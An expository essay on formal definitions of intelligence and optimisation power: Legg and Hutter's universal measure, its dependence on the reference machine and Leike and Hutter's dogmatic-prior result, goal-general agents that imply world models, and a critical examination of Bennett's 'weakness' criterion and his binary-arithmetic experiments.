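In one simple environment, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its action differs from the previous one. A learner that only keeps statistics on single observations and actions misses this pattern, while one that remembers its last two actions finds it. The second learner scores higher here and in many other environments. Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. If the shortest program for chess, including the opponent, takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total score. A perfect score in an environment whose shortest program takes 10 bits adds about a thousandth.

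Legg and Hutter's formula does not include the size of the target. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it does not affect comparisons between agents. The formula weights environments by their complexity instead of their difficulty, and a complex environment can be easy if it rewards everything the agent does. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, which resembles the first term of Kosoy's definition.

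Because the environment provides the rewards, K(u) covers both how the world works and the agent's goal. A complicated goal in a simple world may therefore get as little weight as a simple goal in a complicated world. Legg and Hutter say that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but that they include it in the environment for convenience.

The switch panel shows how much the weights matter. If each predicate has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in the panel language, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, the four sentences of the form "switch 1 is on" receive most of the weight because they are the shortest. Ann can satisfy only two of them, so her success rate falls from 93.75% to about 56%, while someone who controls all four switches still succeeds almost every time. Simplicity weights therefore reflect the difference in what the two people can do, provided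 that the language has short names for the switches.

### Changing the universal machine

That proviso can decide who ranks higher. Suppose Ben controls switches 3 and 4 while 1 and 2 are stuck off. Ann and Ben tie under equal weights and in the original panel language. Now suppose a new code uses 2 bits for each of the sentences "switch 1 is on" and "switch 2 is on", and 5 bits for each of the corresponding sentences about Ben's switches. Ann's two goals then get eight times the weight of Ben's. Swapping the codewords puts Ben ahead by the same factor.

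By the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, but a constant can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A gets the full reward in one environment of 10 bits and nothing in one of 12 bits, agent B does the opposite, and they do equally well everywhere else. A then gains four times as much from its environment as B. On a machine where A's environment takes 14 bits and B's still takes 12, B gains four times as much as A.

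Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the problem has almost no limit. A universal mixture is a weighted average of all the environments in a broad computable class, in which every environment has positive weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, maximises expected reward under such a mixture and so has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own machine. Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that makes it obey any computable policy π, however foolish:

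1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, the reward is zero forever.
3. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every environment still has positive weight, so ξ′ is universal too.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations. No evidence can therefore reduce the agent's belief in ν.
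5. Departing from π can yield an expected reward of at most ε/(1 + ε). As long as following π promises more than ε, the best action is to go on following it.

If ε is 0.01 and following π has an expected value of 0.05, for example, deviating from π has an expected value of at most 0.0099. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because the agent keeps following π to avoid the risk of receiving zero reward forever.

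If ε is small enough, the best agent for ξ′ achieves almost the same reward as π, so π scores almost the maximum when ξ′ supplies the weights. Any computable policy can therefore score close to the maximum on some universal machine. Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a universal prior other than its own. They conclude that the intelligence score is entirely subjective.

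Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a change of machine can alter the ranking, and suggested limiting the complexity of the machine. This would exclude some of the worst cases. To give ν half of the weight, a machine must have π built in, so a dogma about a complicated policy requires a complicated machine. But a policy such as "always press the first button" takes very few bits, so a limit loose enough to admit ordinary programming languages would probably also admit a machine with a dogma about that policy. Legg and Hutter mention attempts to identify the simplest universal machines, but report no elegant solution.

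They also expected that changing from one simple machine to another would matter little for highly intelligent agents, which can cope with many environments. Leike and Hutter's result does not refute this, since it allows any universal machine, but relying on the expectation requires specifying which machines are simple. Adding exploration to AIXI, which Leike and Hutter mention as a remedy, helps an agent overcome a bad prior but does not determine which prior an examiner should use for the scores.

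Yudkowsky's partial ordering needs no weights, because it ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. However, Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which means the ordering cannot rank any policy above another in that class. For any given behaviour, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. The ordering therefore needs a narrower set of domains to rank any mind above another.

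In practice, people often want a narrower set of environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with much prior knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI would, and that nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI drives. A car's software would do worse in environments unrelated to driving, but passengers have no reason to care. Such a test measures competence in a chosen world, and the choice of world replaces the universal machine as the way to weight environments.

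The choice of machine matters less for some practical tests. The C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe as related to their measure, includes questions such as which letter follows a, d, g, j. Its designer, José Hernández-Orallo, chose questions for which one answer fits a much simpler pattern than the others, so only a large change of machine would alter the correct answer. A smaller change can still alter how much each question counts.

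### Comparing power across utility functions

Some researchers want to know how evenly a system's power is spread over goals. Strategy-stealing is the idea that agents can copy any strategy another agent uses to gain influence, and use it to pursue their own goals. This fails if the available AI systems serve some goals much better than others. One proposal therefore calculates an AI system's optimisation power for each utility function in a range and takes the standard deviation of the results. A small standard deviation means that the system serves those goals about equally well.

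Kosoy suggested correcting each result for the complexity of the utility function. Suppose a 100-bit search algorithm works equally well for every goal, but its program must also contain the goal. The program is then 120 bits long for a 20-bit goal and 600 bits long for a 500-bit goal. If every policy that does as well must also contain the goal, such policies are much rarer for the complicated goal. Under a universal distribution over policies, the uncorrected optimisation power is then roughly 120 bits for the simple goal and 600 bits for the complicated one. The standard deviation is 240 bits, although the algorithm is equally good at both tasks.

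Subtracting the length of each goal leaves 100 bits in both cases, so the standard deviation is zero. One reader asked whether the correction meant adding the complexity before taking the standard deviation, but that would give 140 and 1,100 bits and double the spread. The same reader doubted that the original spread was a fault, because an algorithm with a fixed goal inside it does not serve other people's goals as it stands, even if the goal would be easy to replace. That doubt seems reasonable when assessing what a finished system will do for different people, whereas Kosoy's correction suits comparing the methods that produce such systems.

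A low standard deviation shows only that a system's power is similar across goals. A system with no power over anything also has a standard deviation of zero, so one would also need to report the average. Both numbers depend on which utility functions are included and how much each one counts, so correcting for complexity does not remove the need to weight goals.

### Success on every goal up to a given depth

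Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, avoid weights by requiring an agent to do well on every goal in a class. They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities (the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action). The agent observes the full state, has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other.

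The simplest goal is to reach any of a set of acceptable state-action pairs now, at the next step or eventually. A more complex goal is a sequence of these that the agent must achieve in order, or several alternative sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair has eight steps, the goal has a depth of eight.

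An agent counts as general, for a maximum goal depth n and failure rate δ, if its chance of success on every goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 36% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent achieves 40% of the time. Impossible goals don't count against the agent, and success on many easy goals can't make up for falling below the required rate on even one goal.

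They prove that the policy of any such agent contains a model of its environment if n is greater than 1. Someone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can calculate approximate transition probabilities. The bound on the error shrinks as δ falls or n grows. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from the agent's first action which one it is more likely to achieve.

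Suppose, for instance, that a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most r successes or more than r. It signals its choice by first pulling one of two levers. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is 29 and "at most r" when r is 30. We can infer from this switch that the probability is about 30%, and longer sequences of presses give a finer estimate. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small subset of goals that includes comparisons of this kind.

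An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step need not have such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for those goals implies nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method on agents that could fail completely at some goals as long as their average failure rate was low. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

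This definition treats reach and size very differently from a count over random predicates. The best possible chance of success depends on what the agent's actions can do, so having few reachable outcomes doesn't count against the agent. Ann can be a perfectly general agent with two switches if we leave out the panel states she cannot reach. The size of a target doesn't matter either, since a target with one state and a target with half of all states both give a goal of depth one.

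Depth counts the steps in a goal but ignores the length of each step's description. Reaching a patternless set of states on a panel of a hundred switches is a goal of depth one, even though specifying the set takes about 2¹⁰⁰ bits. No physical agent could receive an instruction that long, so for large environments the requirement to succeed on every goal is an idealisation. A practical version would have to include only sets with reasonably short descriptions, and which sets qualify would depend on the language used to describe them.

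## Counting permitted states in Bennett's definition of intelligence

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, defines intelligence by how few examples a system needs to learn a task. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he argues that Legg and Hutter's measure is machine-dependent because an interpreter connects an agent's program to the world. The same program can behave differently under another interpreter, so the program alone does not determine performance. To fix this, Bennett describes the agent as part of the world, using sets of physical states, and compares policies by how much they permit instead of how short they are.

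### States, programs and statements

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, builds a language from four ingredients:

- *States* are world-states.
- *Programs* are predicates, each treated as the set of states that satisfy it.
- *A vocabulary* is a finite collection of programs. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, interpret it as the programs that a particular body can stably carry out.
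- *Statements* are sets of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. A statement asserts all its programs at once, as if "and" joined them.

A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of the original statement's programs, so every statement is a completion of itself. The weakness of a statement is the number of its completions, and its description length is the number of programs in it. Both numbers are finite because the vocabulary is finite.

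Suppose the vocabulary for the panel of four switches has eight programs, "on" and "off" for each switch. For each switch, a statement can contain "on", "off" or neither, so there are 3⁴ = 81 statements, including the empty one.

| Statement | Description length | States where it is true | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing asserted | 0 | 16 | 81 |
| Switch 1 is on | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Switches 1 and 2 are on | 2 | 4 | 9 |
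| Switches 1, 2 and 3 are on | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| All four switches are on | 4 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns put these statements in the same order. Other vocabularies break this agreement.

### What weakness counts

Weakness counts the completions of a statement rather than the states in which it is true. Bennett and colleagues call the set of those states the statement's "truth set" and the set of completions its "extension", a word that earlier sections used for the set of states. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) stresses that weakness is not the size of the truth set. It measures how many further commitments an agent could make, given what it can express.

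Suppose the vocabulary has a program for each of the coloured lamp's four states (unlit, red, green and blue) and one for "lit". The statement "red" then has two completions, "red" and "lit and red". The statement "lit and red" has only one, itself, although both statements are true in exactly the same state.

Among statements with the same truth set, each extra program halves the weakness. This is because a program that is true throughout the truth set can be added or left out without affecting anything else, and including it in the statement removes that choice. The weakest of these statements is therefore the shortest, so Bennett's description of weakness as unrelated to length is too strong.

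The halving also affects an argument about simplicity. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that if the vocabulary contained every set of states, a single program could express any policy. All policies would then be equally simple, and simplicity could not explain why some generalise better. With that vocabulary, a single program can have the same truth set as any policy. But the proof also assumes that a longer statement and its one-program equivalent have the same completions, which is never true under Bennett's definitions.

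### Why the weakest hypothesis should generalise

A task in this formalism consists of inputs, which are incomplete statements, and correct outputs, which are some of their completions. A hypothesis is a statement, and it is correct for a task if it permits exactly the correct outputs for those inputs. Learning means using a small "child" task, made of examples, to choose a hypothesis that will also be correct for a larger "parent" task.

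Several hypotheses usually fit the examples. Bennett's argument for choosing the weakest has four steps:

1. All hypotheses that fit the examples permit the same outputs for the known inputs. They can differ in weakness only through outputs that the known inputs do not cover.
2. Suppose there are N of these other outputs and the hypothesis h permits k of them.
3. Any subset of the N outputs could turn out to be correct, which gives 2ᴺ possibilities. The hypothesis permits everything required in 2ᵏ of them.
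4. If all the possibilities are equally likely, h generalises with probability 2ᵏ/2ᴺ. Each additional permitted output doubles this probability, so the weakest hypothesis has the best chance.

Bennett also argues that weakness is necessary, because a hypothesis that permits fewer outputs than the parent task requires must exclude at least one required output.

The third step uses a more lenient test than Bennett's definition of correctness. Suppose a new input has two possible outputs, x and y. A weaker hypothesis permits both and a stronger one permits only x. The correct set could be empty, x alone, y alone or both. The weaker hypothesis covers the correct set in all four cases and the stronger one in two, as the formula predicts. But the definition requires an exact match, and each hypothesis matches exactly one of the four sets. In general, for any choice of inputs, a given hypothesis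 fits exactly one set of correct outputs. So if every pair of inputs and correct outputs has equal weight, all hypotheses that fit the examples are equally likely to generalise.

The argument therefore works if success means never ruling out something required, but not if permitting too much also counts as failure. *The Wrong Razor* (2026), a conference paper that develops the theory, states the result in terms of "unseen requirements", which fits the first, more lenient reading better.

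Counting permitted outputs is the right measure only if the tasks are suitably distributed. Suppose four new outputs may be required, independently of each other. A weaker hypothesis permits a, b and c, and a stronger one permits only d. If each output is required half the time, the weaker hypothesis permits every required output with probability 1/2 and the stronger one with probability 1/8. If d is required 90% of the time and each of the others 10%, the weaker hypothesis succeeds 10% of the time and the stronger one about 73%. *The Wrong Razor* replaces the assumption of a uniform distribution with exchangeability, meaning that swapping one possible requirement for another does not change the probabilities. This is enough for the number of permitted outputs to determine which hypothesis is more likely to succeed.

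Bennett defends uniform weights by arguing that the environment is impartial between goals. But under uniform weights, the examples provide no evidence about other cases, which is the problem Carnap found with equal weights on state-descriptions. The weakest hypothesis wins because it excludes the least, not because it reflects a pattern that is likely to continue. Bennett acknowledges that another rule could do better for particular combinations of child and parent tasks. People mostly care about such combinations, so much of the argument depends on the assumption of uniform weights.

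### Short hypotheses that exclude too much

Bennett gives "all things are blue crabs" as an example of a simple statement that is far from weak. To prove that minimising length is neither necessary nor sufficient, he constructs a task with two correct hypotheses, one of length one program and the other of length two, where the longer one is weaker. The printed example doesn't quite work, because he overlooks another one-program hypothesis that also fits and is weaker than both.

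In an example with six switches, the vocabulary contains the programs "on" and "off" for each switch, plus "all switches are on" and "switches 1 and 2 differ". The task has two inputs. The first consists of "all switches are on", "switch 1 is on" and "switch 2 is on", and all its completions are correct. The second is "switches 1 and 2 differ", and none of its completions is correct. The shortest correct hypothesis is "all switches are on", which has 64 completions. "Switch 1 is on and switch 2 is on" uses two programs but has 97 completions. A learner that chooses the shortest hypothesis therefore also requires switches 3 to 6 to be on, though the examples give no reason to require this.

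### The binary arithmetic experiments

Bennett compared the two rules on addition and multiplication with 8-bit strings, each made up of four bits of input followed by four bits of output. Each operation has 16 correct strings, one per input. In each trial, the program deleted the bit at one position from all 16 strings, and the task was to restore the missing bits. The program then drew between 4 and 14 complete strings at random as examples and computed the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them.

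A trial counted as a success if the hypothesis reproduced exactly the 16 correct strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials when there were more examples because those trials took longer. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Operation | Examples | Success rate, weakest | Success rate, shortest | Correct strings permitted, weakest | Correct strings permitted, shortest |
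|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 10% ± 3.7 | 75% | 48% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% ± 6.4 | 13% ± 4.8 | 91% | 69% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% ± 10.6 | 24% ± 9.7 | 98% | 91% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% ± 2.6 | 1% ± 1.1 | 74% | 58% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% ± 4.5 | 8% ± 3.4 | 86% | 78% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% ± 6.1 | 21% ± 5.0 | 96% | 93% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. Two of Bennett's later papers describe this as an improvement of 110% to 500%, but the correct range is 10% to 400%. The smallest difference, for addition with six examples, is well within the margin of error. The factor of five comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, or roughly a dozen successes against two or three in about 256 trials. The results with 14 examples are the most convincing, because the weakest hypothesis succeeded more than twice as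 often for both operations.

The last two columns are less informative, although their standard errors are small, at most 1.2 percentage points. They measure the share of correct strings that a hypothesis permits, with no penalty for permitting wrong ones. A hypothesis that allowed both values of every missing bit would therefore score 100%. The success rate, however, requires an exact match, so it tests something that the lenient proof does not guarantee.

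The shortest hypotheses were also a poor baseline. With 14 examples, only two strings remain. If each has one correct value for its missing bit, guessing both at random would succeed a quarter of the time, about as often as the shortest hypothesis did. Bennett measured length in a logic with "not", "and" and "or", where the last digit of a sum is awkward to express because it depends on whether two bits differ. A language with a single symbol for "differs from" might have produced better short hypotheses. The experiment shows that weakness beats one version of description length on two small operations, which does not establish Bennett's broader conclusion that weakness is "a far better proxy" for intelligence.

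### Dependence on the vocabulary

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) treats maximising weakness as a general approach to AI, alongside maximising scale and simplicity. Much of the appeal of maximising weakness rests on the claim that weakness is objective. *The Wrong Razor* argues that simplicity cannot be objective, because on any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis a positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. That code gives a hypothesis with probability P a length of −log₂ P bits, rounded up to a whole number, and the rounding accounts for the factor of two. The claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely therefore rules out almost nothing until someone chooses a code.

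By contrast, the abstract claims that no recoding changes weakness. This is true if recoding means giving the same programs new names or codewords. Weakness depends only on which programs belong to the vocabulary and which of them can be true together, so longer names don't affect it.

Changing the vocabulary can reverse the ranking of two statements even when the states stay the same. On the original panel of four switches, "switches 1 and 2 are on" has nine completions and "all four switches are on" has one. Adding a single program for "all four switches are on" creates no new state, but the statement made of that program alone has 16 completions, because each of the four separate "on" programs can be added or left out. "Switches 1 and 2 are on" now has only 13, so the statement that is true in one state counts as weaker than the statement that is true in four.

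The vocabulary also determines which hypotheses exist. If we replace the programs for switch 2 with "switch 2 matches switch 1" and "switch 2 differs from switch 1", no statement is equivalent to "switch 2 is on", because statements can join programs only with "and". In the panel language used for description length, the same change made "switch 2 is on" longer to express, but still possible.

Bennett says that the dependence "is intended". He treats the vocabulary as a physical fact about the agent's sensors, limbs and internal parts, rather than a notation that an observer chooses. An agent with different sensors can make different distinctions, so it should get a different count. This is a better answer than Legg and Hutter have for the choice of universal machine, because one can investigate a body. But someone who models the panel's controller must still decide whether "all four switches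 are on" is a program of its own or only a combination of four others, and the example shows that this decision can reverse the result.

Bennett's more recent work derives some vocabularies from others. Under his Law of the Stack, a system consists of layers, such as cells, organs and an organism. The completions that a lower layer's policy leaves open supply the programs for the layer above. If the lower policy has three completions, the layer above has at most three programs and so at most 2³ = 8 statements. A restrictive policy at one level thus limits how weak any policy can be at the next. This traces each higher vocabulary to the one below it, but Bennett says that we cannot know what lies at the bottom.

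*The Wrong Razor* also proposes a continuous version, "μ-weakness", which does not change when one describes the same space with different variables. A size based on a fixed measure μ has this property if μ is carried over to the new variables. This invariance does not determine μ, so in the cube factory example someone would still have to decide which quantity is uniformly distributed.

### Large permitted sets and small targets

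Bennett's definition favours weaker policies, which leave more possibilities open, whereas an optimiser scores more for reaching a smaller target set. The two criteria are compatible because Bennett's definition uses weakness to rank only policies that are already correct for the known task. Without that condition, the best policy would be the empty statement, which permits everything and so does nothing to achieve the task.

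In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett connects weakness with free energy, a quantity that some neuroscientists think living systems minimise. Let V be the set of futures in which an organism survives, all equally acceptable, and let P be the subset of V that the organism's policy leaves open. The free energy is then log₂(|V|/|P|). This has the same form as optimisation power, with V as the whole space and P as the target, but Bennett wants it to be as small as possible.

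If the policy permits only futures in V, and F is the set of all possible futures, the total narrowing splits into two parts:

log₂(|F|/|P|) = log₂(|F|/|V|) + log₂(|V|/|P|).

With equal weights, log₂(|F|/|V|) is the optimisation power needed to secure survival. Bennett's free energy is whatever the policy rules out beyond that.

Suppose the futures are the sixteen arrangements of the four switches, and the goal is to have switches 1 and 2 on. A policy that turns on all four narrows the possibilities by 4 bits, although the goal needs only 2. A policy that turns on switches 1 and 2 and leaves the others unspecified narrows them by 2. Both score 2 bits of optimisation power for this goal. If it later turns out that switch 4 must be off, the less restrictive policy still works, but the other has to change.
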